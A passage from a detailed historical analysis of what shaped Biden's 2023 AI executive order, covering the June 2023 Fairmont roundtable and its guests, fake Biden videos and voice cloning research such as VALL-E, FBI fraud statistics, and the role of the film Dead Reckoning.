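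The statement shows that by October Obama took the extreme dangers seriously, naming a new strain of smallpox and attacks on critical infrastructure. He was glad that the administration was also considering problems that could be far more common, such as the erosion of a shared basis of facts. He drew a lesson from social media, where a small group of people had built the platforms with almost no oversight and much of the damage was done before anyone understood it. Biden had made much the same argument to PCAST on April 4, two months before the phone call, so on this point Obama was more likely reinforcing Biden's view than supplying it.

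Zients told Landers and Barr that Obama's advice had been "critical", though a chief of staff would probably have said as much about a former president who was popular with his party's voters. The story is credible because both offices confirmed it and the named participants were the officials running the policy. By this account, Biden not only received briefings on AI but also recruited an adviser.

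### Reid Hoffman and the June fundraisers

Reid Hoffman was an early investor in OpenAI and sat on Microsoft's board. In an episode of his own podcast, *Masters of Scale*, he described a private conversation with Biden in San Francisco (*Inside Reid Hoffman's meeting with President Biden*). The interviewer, Bob Safian, introduced him as a colleague and asked friendly questions.

Hoffman was struck that Biden did not pretend to be an expert. He said the president asked whether there were more important questions than the ones he had brought, and whether the people he had working on AI were doing the right things and talking to the right people. Above all, Biden wanted to know what AI would mean for most Americans' jobs, for the way they care for their families and for education. Hoffman partly acted out Biden's side of the conversation, so the lines he attributes to the president are paraphrases.

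He concluded that Biden was optimistic about AI, more from faith in people than from knowledge of the technology. Reed, who was promoting an order full of safeguards, had described a president who was alarmed as well as impressed. Their different impressions are not surprising, since one man invested in AI and the other was a White House aide. Biden may have shown each of them what he thought they could help with, and his questions about jobs and schools fit either optimism or alarm.

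The date of the conversation is harder to establish. Hoffman recorded the episode after October 30 and before the end of the year, because he discusses the signed order and Safian looks ahead to 2024. Safian says that the meeting took place "several weeks back", which hardly fits Biden's visit of June 19 and 20, 19 weeks before the signing. The meeting could have been on September 27, when there was time for one after the press left the Fairmont at 12:22 and before the motorcade set off at 2:49, although Collins's reports do not mention Hoffman. It could equally have been in mid-November, when Biden was back in San Francisco for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit.

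Hoffman's conversation with Biden could not have influenced the executive order if it took place in November. If it took place in September, Biden had already announced that he would take executive action, and he signed the order less than five weeks later. Hoffman does not claim to have changed anything in the order. His account is more useful as a description of how Biden asked about AI than as part of the explanation for the order.

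Hoffman had access to Biden in June. He co-hosted one of two Silicon Valley fundraisers that the president attended for his 2024 campaign on Monday, June 19, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'*. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was also a host that June. The newspaper reported no conversation about AI at either event. Someone probably raised the subject, but there is no basis for counting the fundraisers as briefings. On June 20, at the Fairmont, Biden met a group that included some of the technology industry's best-known critics.

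## The San Francisco meeting of June 20, 2023

Biden met with eight outside guests at the Fairmont that Tuesday afternoon. Prabhakar and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, also attended. Alex Gangitano's *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (2023) include the White House's guest list and the times of Biden's movements. Six of the guests later talked or wrote about the private part of the meeting, so outsiders probably know more about that part than about any of Biden's other closed sessions on AI.

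### The guests

- Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, was known for criticizing social media companies. He feared that AI would multiply the false information that spreads on their platforms.
- Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, was a veteran children's advocate. He thought AI could worsen young people's mental health.
- Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist, noticed as a student at MIT that her AI projects worked less well on her darker-skinned face than on her classmates' faces, according to TIME's *Joy Buolamwini*. She founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 and was concerned about discrimination by systems already in use.
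- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, created ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled pictures that gave researchers a common test for image recognition, according to TIME's profile of her. She worried that universities could no longer afford to do leading research.
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford and associate director of Li's institute, worked on the ethics of technology and shared her concern about the dominance of big companies.
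- Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI from 2013 until late 2022, according to The Conference Board's *Oren Etzioni*. He called himself an AI optimist, though he had urged guardrails on the technology in a 2017 newspaper essay.
- Jennifer Doudna, a biochemist at Berkeley, shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for CRISPR-Cas9, a tool for editing DNA, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *Jennifer Doudna Short Bio* (2024). In the abstract of a talk that year, Doudna (2023), in *The Future of ML in Biology*, expected machine learning to have "profound impacts" on biological research and wrote of challenges as well as opportunities.
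- Sal Khan founded Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers free lessons online, and had released an AI tutor called Khanmigo in March. When he first tried GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind it, he immediately saw that students could use it to cheat, as Fortune (2023) reported.

Nobody from the leading AI companies was there. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had come to the White House in May, and Diamond wrote that Biden wanted a "non-industry perspective" this time. (UPI's preview, one of the stories in the American Presidency Project's *ICYMI* (2023), had promised several big tech executives.)

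De Vynck and Lima, in *Biden meets with tech company critics on AI*, described the guests as civil society leaders who had criticized Big Tech. That description fits Harris, Steyer and Buolamwini better than the others. Khan's AI tutor depended on OpenAI's model. Li had led AI work at Google Cloud, had sat on Twitter's board, and was a scientific partner at Radical Ventures, which invests in AI start-ups. Etzioni's biography lists him as a venture partner at Madrona, another investment firm. The group was a fair counterweight to the four chief executives, but several members had a stake in AI's success.

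The White House also didn't invite any of the researchers known mainly for warning that AI could cause human extinction. Such warnings were in the news. In May, a group of scientists and executives, including OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, had signed a one-sentence letter about the "risk of extinction", and Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had left Google to speak more openly about the dangers.

Harris came closest to representing this view. In a talk in March, he had said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. An NPR host asked him about that figure the week of the meeting, in an interview that the San Francisco station KALW carried as *Takeaways from the roundtable with President Biden on artificial intelligence*. He did not say whether he was part of that half, but he called the stakes "incredibly high".

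Harris did not say he had raised extinction with Biden, and none of the other five guests mentioned it in their accounts of the discussion. They may have left it out, but given who was in the room, Biden was much more likely to hear about false arrests, fake videos and cures for cancer than about loss of control.

### Reed's connection with Steyer

Steyer already knew Bruce Reed, his former adviser and one of the officials in charge of the policy. Both had also contributed to *Which Side of History?*, a 2020 anthology on technology and democracy, according to Common Sense Media.

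Reed was with Biden in San Francisco. Gangitano's reports list him in the motorcade that left the hotel after the meeting and on the president's helicopter. The White House's list of attendees does not include him, but Etzioni remembered "some key members" of Biden's staff in the room, so Reed may well have been one of them.

This does not show that Reed put Steyer on the list. The White House had reason to invite Steyer anyway, because he ran a well-known children's organization and Biden had been asking Congress to ban advertising aimed at children. It does mean that Steyer hardly needed a meeting with the president to get the administration's attention, and neither did some of the others. Li had served on the federal task force that designed a shared computing resource for researchers, and Harris told NPR that he was talking separately with OSTP and other officials about specific proposals.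 Biden's staff had probably heard many of these arguments already, but at the meeting Biden heard them himself.

### What Biden said first

Biden spoke for about four minutes before the reporters left (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*). He greeted Newsom, recalled his meetings with PCAST and the company chiefs, and said he now wanted "to hear directly from the experts". He expected more technological change in the next 10 years than in the last 50. He said AI was already helping people search the internet and avoid traffic and would help with disease and climate change, but that it also carried risks to society, the economy and national security.

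Biden spent most of the rest of his remarks listing what the government had done. He cited the Blueprint, his February order on equity, and a May plan to fund responsible AI research. He again compared AI to social media and repeated his call for a privacy law. He also announced that Vice President Kamala Harris would meet civil rights and consumer groups in July.

Biden then asked the press to leave, explaining to the guests, "I have a lot to learn, and we also have a lot to discuss." He or his speechwriters may have planned this courtesy to the eight experts, but it is consistent with Hoffman's later impression that Biden did not pretend to know the subject.

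As they left, the reporters shouted questions about a plea deal involving Biden's son Hunter, but none about AI. Biden said, "I'm very proud of my son."

### The private discussion

Etzioni described the meeting soon afterward on GeekWire's *Shift AI podcast*. He said staff ushered the guests into a room, the president came in, and each guest had a chance to talk to him. Etzioni found Biden engaged and witty and thought he asked "really good questions". Reich told the San Francisco Chronicle that Biden was "very engaged" and also praised his questions. Steyer told the Los Angeles Times that Biden was really engaged.

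Three guests using the same word is some evidence of Biden's interest, but people who have just met a president seldom describe him as uninterested. None of the three repeated any of the good questions. The most specific detail anyone recalled about Biden's side of the conversation was his enthusiasm for curing cancer. Etzioni said the president was passionate about a bold effort against it and thought AI had a "tremendous role to play" in transforming biology. This is easy to believe because Biden had run a national cancer initiative as vice president after his son Beau died of the disease. Doudna may have encouraged the idea, but she seems to have left no public account of the meeting.

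#### Disinformation

More guests mentioned disinformation than anything else. Harris said he concentrated on "truth, trust and democracy" with Biden. He argued that social media had already made falsehoods easy to spread, and that AI would make them easy to produce as well. On NPR he gave two examples, a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft and a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon, and warned that such fakes can move the stock market.

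Etzioni recalled a discussion of "extreme misinformation" around elections. He said that officials need hours or days to identify and answer a flood of fakes, and that in a close race the damage may be done by then. Steyer said that AI's effect on democracy came up, and Li and Reich wrote afterwards that deepfakes were a "very real near-term threat". The subject comes up in four separate accounts, so there is little doubt that Biden heard about it at some length.

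#### Discrimination

Buolamwini remembered the meeting differently. In Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism*, an interview from the same week, she said she was hopeful because the conversation had started with AI's effects on real people. Her main example was Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in front of his wife and two young daughters in 2020 because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect. She seems to have raised his case with Biden, although this isn't entirely clear from her answer.

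A facial recognition system turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers and looks for the closest match in a database. It learns which differences matter from a large number of example faces. If few of those faces have dark skin, the system is worse at telling dark-skinned people apart and more likely to pick the wrong one. In a police search, the culprit's photograph may also be missing from the database, but the system can still return whoever looks most similar. Williams said that everybody with a driver's license is "essentially in a photo lineup".

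Buolamwini also described hiring software that repeated sexist decisions and medical algorithms that wrongly denied people care. The Blueprint had addressed these harms before ChatGPT existed, and most of them don't involve generative AI. Harris also remembered the discussion of facial recognition and predictive policing, which supports Buolamwini's account. That account is evidence that Biden's meetings on AI that year did not simply drop the older civil rights agenda in favor of chatbots and deepfakes.

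#### Public money for research

Li and Reich wrote in an article for their institute, Stanford HAI (2023), that they had told Biden it was "America's moonshot moment for AI" and that the government should invest in AI as it had in NASA. They said 65 percent of new AI PhDs went to industry and fewer than 1 percent to government, partly because companies had better computers and paid more.

In 2022, they added, industry had produced 32 significant AI breakthroughs, universities three and the government none. Li used the same numbers in *Dr. Fei-Fei Li on President Joe Biden's AI Meeting* but called them machine learning models, which is a narrower and better description. A count of finished models would miss a breakthrough in how to train them, which may not cost much. But the shortage matters most for finished models, because training a large one takes huge amounts of data and thousands of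 specialized chips running for weeks, which very few universities can afford.

They proposed two remedies. The first was the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power that PCAST later also supported. Li and Reich complained that Britain's planned public research cloud was five times the size of the American one. The second remedy, which Li suggested, was a set of national laboratories modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva where countries share machines that no single university could afford.

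Stanford would have been among the beneficiaries. The administration already supported the shared computing pool, so Biden was being asked to do more of something he favored, but it was up to Congress to fund it.

Steyer said that a couple of people at the meeting had used the word "moonshot," and Etzioni remembered it as well, but it did not mean the same thing to everyone. In the San Francisco Chronicle's headline, California leaders were asking for a "moonshot moment" to regulate AI, while Li and Reich wanted a moonshot to build it. They accepted careful regulation but warned that stifling innovation could let another country take the lead and cause deaths by delaying medical discoveries.

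#### Children and schools

Steyer told Biden that young people could be the big winners or losers from AI. He was worried about their mental health, and about leaving the technology to "a small handful of large companies who may or may not be well-meaning".

The clearest sign of disagreement concerned education. Buolamwini said that some of those present had expressed excitement about AI in schools, and that this concerned her. She said the systems going into education relied on models whose makers would not reveal their training data, and that some of the workers who labelled the toxic parts of such data earned one or two dollars an hour for traumatic work. She did not say who had expressed the excitement. Khan is the obvious candidate, since he ran a tutor built on this kind of model, and he discussed the meeting on local television that evening (NBC Bay Area, *A closer look*). But she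 may also have meant Li, who counted education among AI's benefits when she talked to reporters.

This reflected a larger disagreement about how much of the existing technology was worth keeping. Buolamwini thought its foundations were bad enough that "we need a start-over". Khan had already built a product on them, and Li and Reich wanted universities to have the computing power to build similar systems.

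Biden does not seem to have had to choose. Harris said that the group talked about the different issues and "didn't focus on the specific regulatory proposals". Elsewhere, Harris had been discussing legal liability with officials. The theory is that a company will be slower to release a model if it has to pay for the harm the model does. If Harris is right that nothing so concrete came up at the Fairmont, particular clauses of the executive order probably did not originate there. Zients's office was also already working on federal actions by then.

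### "Take as long as you need"

The best-known story about the meeting comes from Boak and O'Brien, who wrote in October that Biden's AI meetings could run over schedule. As an example, they quoted him telling the advocates at the Fairmont, "This is important. Take as long as you need."

They did not say who had told them this. Reed is a likely source, because they interviewed him for the same article and he had been in San Francisco with Biden. The guests' accounts of the meeting do not include the remark. It resembles the instruction that Landers and Barr reported a few days later, except that Biden gave that one to his own advisers. He could easily have said it twice, but aides could also have moved the remark from one story to another as they retold it.

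The published schedule and Gangitano's reports make a partial check possible.

| June 20, Pacific time | Schedule | Pool reports |
|---|---|---|
| Biden begins the AI event | 1:00 p.m. | 1:13 p.m. |
| Reporters leave the room | not given | 1:17 p.m. |
| Motorcade leaves the Fairmont | not given | 2:50 p.m. |
| Helicopter leaves San Francisco | 2:30 p.m. | 3:12 p.m. |
| Helicopter lands in Larkspur | 3:10 p.m. | 3:18 p.m. |

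The private session lasted at most 93 minutes, from 1:17 to 2:50. Divided equally, that would have given each of the eight guests less than 12 minutes, even if Biden had asked no questions. This fits Etzioni's memory that everyone got a turn.

It is hard to tell whether the meeting ran over. It started 13 minutes late, and the helicopter took off 42 minutes late. A long conversation could account for the remaining half hour. But the schedule allowed 40 minutes for a flight that took six, so either the planners had left a lot of slack or 2:30, the scheduled takeoff time, was actually when Biden was supposed to leave the hotel. If it was the hotel time, he left 20 minutes late and the meeting ran over by only about seven minutes. He landed only eight minutes behind schedule.

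The motorcade's departure time also doesn't show when the discussion ended. Biden could have stayed afterward to pose for photographs, talk to Newsom or make phone calls. He had little reason to hurry, since his next event, a fundraiser in Kentfield, wasn't due to start until 4:15, and he reached the house at 3:42.

Biden probably did say something like this. It fits a meeting where eight people each spoke and the president left somewhat late. The times are just as consistent with a meeting that ran roughly to plan, so they can't confirm the quotation and are weak evidence that he disrupted his day for the subject.

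### What the guests did next

In his NPR interview, Harris urged listeners to call their members of Congress. He wanted international limits on AI and compared the task to the work that had kept nuclear weapons to nine countries.

Buolamwini wanted the White House to make the Blueprint binding on federal agencies through its budget office, and then to push for a federal law. She also called on the government to halt a facial recognition trial that had reached checkpoints at 25 airports. Her book *Unmasking AI* came out that autumn, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) wrote that she had recently advised Biden before he issued his order. That is accurate, though "advised" may suggest a closer relationship than one roundtable.

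Li met Biden again in March 2024, when she was in the audience for his State of the Union address. In an NPR interview a day later, carried by Connecticut Public as *Why one AI expert was pleased Biden addressed AI during his State* (2024), she said he recognized her from the June meeting. She told him he had made history by mentioning AI in the speech, and he smiled and answered, "yes, and we have to keep it safe." The exchange suggests that he remembered the Fairmont meeting, or at least her face.

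Etzioni credits the meeting with changing his career. He told a conference in October 2024 that he had gone in "pitching an exciting idea" and come out "very scared about deepfakes", according to Madrona's *IA Summit 2024* (2024). He looked for tools to help election officials and journalists recognize fakes, and found that the good ones were available mainly to intelligence agencies and large corporations. So he founded TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit with a free website for checking suspicious pictures, video and audio. Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber, funded it.

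*Q&A* (Price, 2024) reports that Etzioni told the story of the meeting again to an audience in Seattle. In the GeekWire podcast, much closer to the event, he remembered disinformation as one of two topics, alongside moonshots. He did not say then that it had frightened him, but he did already say that he wanted to use research and tools to build a response to election fakes. The later version is tidier, and founders like a good origin story, but the connection between the meeting and the project looks real.

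TrueMedia.org ran each file through several detection programs, from companies and universities, and combined their results. This works better than a single detector because different programs tend to make different mistakes. Etzioni put the site's accuracy above 90 percent and acknowledged that this left many errors. Suppose users submit 1,000 recordings, of which 100 are fake, and the site correctly classifies 90 percent of each kind. It flags 90 of the fakes and 90 of the 900 genuine recordings, so half of its warnings are false. The share of false warnings falls if most submissions are fake. Etzioni employed human analysts to check the results.

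## Fake images, cloned voices and a film: what aides said alarmed Biden

Deepfakes alarmed Biden too, according to Bruce Reed. In an interview published on the morning of the signing, Reed told Boak and O'Brien that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had seen how AI "can make bad poetry". Biden had also "seen and heard" voice cloning, which Reed called "incredible and terrifying" and said could turn three seconds of speech into "an entire fake conversation". Reed had also watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* with Biden at Camp David, the presidential retreat.

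Nearly every later story about what frightened Biden comes from this interview. Reed gave no dates, but most of what he said has some support elsewhere. The dog was presumably the generated picture of Commander from the Oval Office, and the bad poetry may well have been ChatGPT's Springsteen song, which Diamond had described in June. A few hours after the interview appeared, Biden mentioned watching a fake of himself. The film is the only detail for which Reed is the sole source, but he was there, and a senior aide would have little reason to invent it.

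Boak and O'Brien also wrote that the possibility of false images and sounds led Biden to prioritize labelling and watermarking AI content, and that he wanted to protect older Americans from phone scammers who sound like a loved one. They did not attribute either statement, though Reed is again the likely source. The updated story on PBS that afternoon includes neither, probably because the reporters needed the space for the signing.

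### The fake Bidens of 2023

People had been making AI imitations of Biden since before he was president. Know Your Meme's *AI Joe Biden Voice Clips* traces one of the first popular examples to March 2020, when a YouTube user posted a clip of an imitation of his voice giving a false explanation of COVID-19.

Cloning a voice became much easier in January 2023. That month, a start-up called ElevenLabs released a test version of a program that needed only a few minutes of a person's speech, as Fortune (2023) reported in February. Users could type any text and get a recording of that voice reading it. At first the service was free and anonymous. After a burst of abuse, the company began asking for payment details, but free programs with the same abilities were already online.

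By early February, a video in which Biden appeared to attack transgender people had hundreds of thousands of views. Whoever made it took a CNN broadcast from January 25, in which Biden announced that he was sending tanks to Ukraine. They replaced the sound with a cloned voice and altered his mouth to match. Software for this kind of editing uses videos of people talking to learn which mouth shapes go with which sounds. It then redraws the mouth in each frame and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. According to Fortune, most Twitter users realized that Biden was unlikely to have said such a thing, but some seemed to believe it and others were unsure.

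In another clip made with the ElevenLabs program, Biden appeared to announce a nuclear attack on Russia. The fake announcement of a military draft, which Harris cited on NPR after the San Francisco meeting, had also gone viral by June. That summer, people shared two doctored versions of a video of Biden at Fort Liberty, North Carolina. Snopes thought AI might have produced the words added to the first.

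The still images that Reed mentioned would have come from a different kind of program. Image generators learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures. Many start with random speckles and remove them a little at a time, moving toward a picture that fits the user's description. Reed did not say what the fake pictures of Biden showed or who had made them.

It is also unclear which fake video Biden watched. In the official transcript of the signing, the Biden administration's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (2023), he is explaining what fraudsters can do with a three-second recording when he interrupts himself to say, "I've watched one of me on a couple". The sentence breaks off in laughter, and he goes on, "I said, 'When the hell did I say that?'" Kilander (2023), in the Independent article *Biden’s AI concerns were fuelled by a Mission*, completes the phrase with "of occasions".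 That is probably what he meant, but he could have seen one fake twice or two different ones.

Biden seems to have added the line on the spot, in the middle of a sentence about fraud, which is good evidence that he had seen a fake. Because the line is a joke, it doesn't show that the fake fooled him. A clip of himself starting a nuclear war is unlikely to have made him wonder when he said it, but one of the milder fakes or a sample prepared by his staff might have.

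The most notorious fake of Biden came after the order and so could not have influenced it. In January 2024, an automated phone call in his voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) estimates that the call reached tens of thousands of people. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the 40-second recording for $150 with ElevenLabs, which by then offered voice cloning for as little as $5 a month. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, was fined $6 million, and the phone company that transmitted it was fined $1 million.

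### Three seconds of speech

Reed and Biden both used the three-second figure on the same day, so they probably took it from the same briefing. Neither named a source. The obvious candidate is *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Microsoft researchers published in January 2023. It describes VALL-E, a system that can imitate a voice it has never processed before from a three-second recording, with no further training.

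VALL-E treats speech much as ChatGPT treats text, as a sequence to continue:

1. A compression program cuts the recording into 75 slices per second and describes each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a list of 1,024. Three seconds of speech become 225 slices, or 1,800 codes. The first code in each slice captures broad features, including much of what identifies the speaker, and the others add finer detail.
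2. Another program converts the words of the recording, and the new words that the user wants to hear, into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language.
3. A language model takes the phonemes and the recording's first codes and predicts the first code of the next slice, then the one after that, until it has covered the new text.
4. A second model fills in the other seven codes for every slice, and the compression program runs in reverse to turn them all into sound.

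The new speech comes out in the same voice because Wang and colleagues trained the system on 60,000 hours of audiobooks, read by about 7,000 people. In an audiobook, the person who starts a sentence normally finishes it, so the most probable continuation of three seconds of a voice is more of that voice. To check how much the three-second recording mattered, the researchers withheld it from the model that predicts the first codes. Their software for comparing speakers then rated the result's similarity to the original voice at 0.236, down from 0.585 with the recording, on a scale from −1 to 1.

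VALL-E also reproduced any echo in the three-second sample and could copy the speaker's emotion, such as anger. This would be useful to a scammer faking an emergency, who would want a frightened voice on a bad line.

Listeners scored the results from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real speaker. With audiobook recordings from 40 speakers, VALL-E averaged 4.38, against 4.5 for genuine recordings. With speakers who had more varied accents, it averaged 3.81, against 4.29. It sometimes slurred, dropped or repeated words, and a speech recognition program got 5.9 percent of the words in VALL-E's speech wrong, compared with 2.2 percent for real speech. For the speakers with more varied accents, similarity as measured by software rose from 0.382 with three-second samples to 0.484 with ten-second samples.

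So the three-second figure was accurate for the best laboratory system of the time, at least when strangers judged short sentences, but the program behind most of the fake Biden clips needed minutes of speech. The difference matters for a private person whose only public speech may be a voicemail greeting or a few seconds in a friend's video, but hardly for a president, who has left thousands of hours of recordings.

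Reed's "entire fake conversation" went further than the research, because VALL-E only read out text that somebody supplied. To hold a conversation, a scammer would have had to type each answer and wait for the audio while a worried relative asked questions. A language model can now write the answers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) describes ViKing, an experimental system that connects a language model to synthetic speech and a phone line and gets sensitive information out of people by itself. With a cloned voice, such a system could do roughly what Reed described.

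### Listeners and scammers since 2023

The imitations kept improving. Microsoft's next version, which *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes, reached what its developers called "human parity".

Barrington and colleagues tested ElevenLabs, the program behind the New Hampshire call. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans and recruited 604 listeners for two experiments. In the first, 304 people heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. The researchers did not tell them that some voices were artificial, just as a scam caller would not. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners took them for the same person about 80 percent of the time. They rarely confused two real people with similar voices, so they weren't just saying yes to every pair.

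In the second experiment, 300 people heard single clips and tried to tell whether each was AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 percent of the clones and 67 percent of the real voices, while guessing would have got 50 percent right. They did better with longer clips, but most were short, averaging about five seconds.

None of this settles whether a clone would fool your family, as Biden put it at the signing before changing it to "fool you", because the listeners did not know the speakers. A mother knows her daughter's voice far better, but she would also be listening in a panic. The clones could also still improve. Other researchers had found that AI-generated faces can strike people as more human than real ones, but Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, did not find the same effect with cloned voices.

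Listeners did worse when Bhatti and colleagues tested them on something closer to a real scam. The researchers wrote the openings of four fraudulent calls, about a bank, taxes, a lottery and a prize, and had both people and AI voices perform them, complete with "um" and "uh". Twenty-two listeners classified the clips correctly only 37.5 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI voices also had. The study was small, with two human speakers and two AI voices, neither of them a clone of a particular person, so the exact figure doesn't mean much. But the signs people use to recognize a human caller no longer work very well.

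The best figures on fraud come from the FBI, which collects complaints about internet crime. It counted AI-related cases for the first time in its report on 2025, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. These are some of the totals in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026):

| Type of fraud | AI-related complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
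| Business email compromise (often posing as an executive) | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Technical support | 574 | $19.5 million |
| Romance and confidence, including distress calls | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Biden was worried about a scam in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, which the FBI calls a distress scam. Victims reported losing a little over $5 million to it in 2025, less than 1 percent of the AI-related losses. People reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime overall.

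His concern about older people was better supported. People aged 60 and over made 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but suffered 39 percent of the losses, about $112,000 per complaint. Most of the money lost in AI-related complaints, though, went to fake investments, where scammers use AI to write thousands of different conversations and make videos of celebrities and executives recommending a scheme.

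These figures could be too high or too low. Many victims of a good voice clone will never learn that the voice was fake, and the FBI thinks people often fail to notice AI in investment scams. But someone who sent money to a stranger with a vaguely familiar voice may prefer to blame AI, and callers were pretending to be grandchildren long before they could clone voices. News coverage can also make AI's role look bigger than it is. MeriTalk reported that people impersonating government officials took nearly $800 million in 2025, sometimes using AI-generated voice messages, but the FBI connected less than 1 percent of that sum with AI.

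In October 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reported on one distress scam and included an expert's advice that every family agree on a safe word. A month later, the Federal Trade Commission warned about callers who pose as a grandchild needing money for bail or car repairs and insist on secrecy, according to *FTC Warns Families About Grandkid Emergency Scams* (CyberSec24, 2026). Three years after Biden's speech, both the safe word and the warning still relied on the person answering the phone to recognize the scam.

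### The film at Camp David

The villain of *Dead Reckoning* is the Entity, a rogue, sentient AI that sinks a submarine in the opening minutes, killing its crew, and tries to take over world politics by manipulating digital information. It most resembles the real risk of loss of control, although researchers who worry about that do not generally think an AI would have to be sentient to be dangerous. The Entity also fakes the voice of one of the heroes, which is closer to what Biden had already seen.

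Reed spoke fairly lightly about the film, telling the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned about what could go wrong with AI" before it, "he saw plenty more to worry about". Reed took for granted that Biden was already concerned. Boak and O'Brien presented the evening as relaxation, and as a sign that the president couldn't get away from the subject.

Within days, press coverage was describing the film as a cause of the order. On November 1, Hagy and Jones (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order*, that the Entity had "helped inspire" Biden to sign it. Kilander's article the next day, as its title suggests, described the film as increasing his concerns. The entertainment site The A.V. Club made the strongest claim that same week. *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission: Impossible*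 traced the start of his concern to the film.

These writers had no new information, and all of them quoted Reed's sentence from the Associated Press. The A.V. Club mistakenly called him chief of staff. Their articles were more careful than their headlines. Hagy and Jones wrote that the order was "months in the making" and that Biden had been alarmed before he saw the film. The A.V. Club conceded that it "wasn't exclusively the movie", though its article was lighthearted and wished for a sequel in which Tom Cruise's character fights gerrymandering.

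The dates indicate that the film did not start Biden's interest in AI. It came out on July 12, 2023. By then Biden had watched the ChatGPT demonstration, and he had discussed AI with PCAST in April, 14 weeks before the release, and with the guests at the Fairmont three weeks before it. Hagy and Jones could not establish when Biden saw the film, and Reed said only that it was one weekend. Even if the White House borrowed a copy a little before the release, the PCAST meeting almost certainly came first.

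The film may still have led Biden to take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously, as people sometimes do after seeing a risk in a story. He could have seen it on any of about 15 weekends between its release and the signing of the order, while his staff were still working on the text. The guests at the Fairmont do not seem to have raised loss of control with him, so the Entity may have been one of the more vivid pictures of that danger he saw in 2023. But Reed, who watched the film with him, did not mention any question, instruction or change to the order that came out of the evening.

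## How Biden described the danger in public

Biden publicly raised the idea of losing control of AI twice in June 2023, more than a month before *Dead Reckoning* reached cinemas, so the film did not introduce him to it. In most of his other statements that year, he talked about privacy, discrimination, deception, jobs and national security. Speechwriters presumably prepared many of these lines, so his asides and unscripted answers are often better evidence of what he was thinking.

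### From "it could be" to "enormous danger"

When a reporter asked on April 4 whether AI was dangerous, Biden answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be." His prepared remarks a few minutes earlier had also covered privacy, bias and disinformation.

A month later he sounded more certain. "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger," he told the company chiefs at the White House on May 4, in a video he posted on Twitter that Fox News quoted. The setting probably explains some of the difference. He could be vague in April because he was answering a shouted question. At the May meeting he wanted four executives to take responsibility for their products, and wanted the public to see him telling them to.

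Biden did not yet rank AI among the greatest threats. In his *Remarks at a Democratic National Committee Reception in New York City* (2023), six days after he met the executives, he told donors that climate change was "the only existential threat any of us face." He talked at length about insulin prices, Vladimir Putin and the national debt, but not about AI.

### The "eight leading scientists"

On June 1, Biden gave the *Commencement Address at the United States Air Force Academy in Colorado Springs* (2023). He told the graduates that new technologies, "from AI and 3D printing", could change the character of conflict. Then he seems to have departed from his prepared text. He said he had met in the Oval Office with eight leading AI scientists, after first saying 12, and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning". He added that there was "a lot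 to deal with" and soon moved on to a new bomber.

By "overtake", the scientists may have meant that they expected AI to become better than people at thinking and planning, or that they feared it would take over thinking and planning from people altogether. Only the second is loss of control, though the first would make it easier. Biden did not explain which he meant, but "very worried" suggests that he had heard more than a prediction that AI would outperform people.

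The scientists are hard to identify because none of Biden's known AI meetings before June 1 fits his description. The ChatGPT demonstration took place in the room he described, but the people Diamond named there were aides, and only Prabhakar was a scientist. PCAST had many scientists, and eight of them could have attended its April 4 meeting with Biden, but that meeting was in the State Dining Room, and few council members specialized in AI.

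The guests on May 4, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, knew more about the technology. Altman and Amodei had both publicly warned of extreme dangers by the time Biden spoke in Colorado, so he could well have heard the worry from them. But they were part of a group of four executives, and Biden had mentioned eight scientists. The Fairmont meeting had eight outside guests, several of them scientists, but it took place 19 days after the speech.

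Biden may also have held a private session that the White House did not announce. At the Fairmont, he recalled meeting his science council "and some of America's top minds" earlier in the year, which could mean that the top minds were a separate group. But in September he used almost the same phrase for the council itself, according to the transcript *Joe Biden Meets With His Science and Tech Advisors in San Francisco* (2023).

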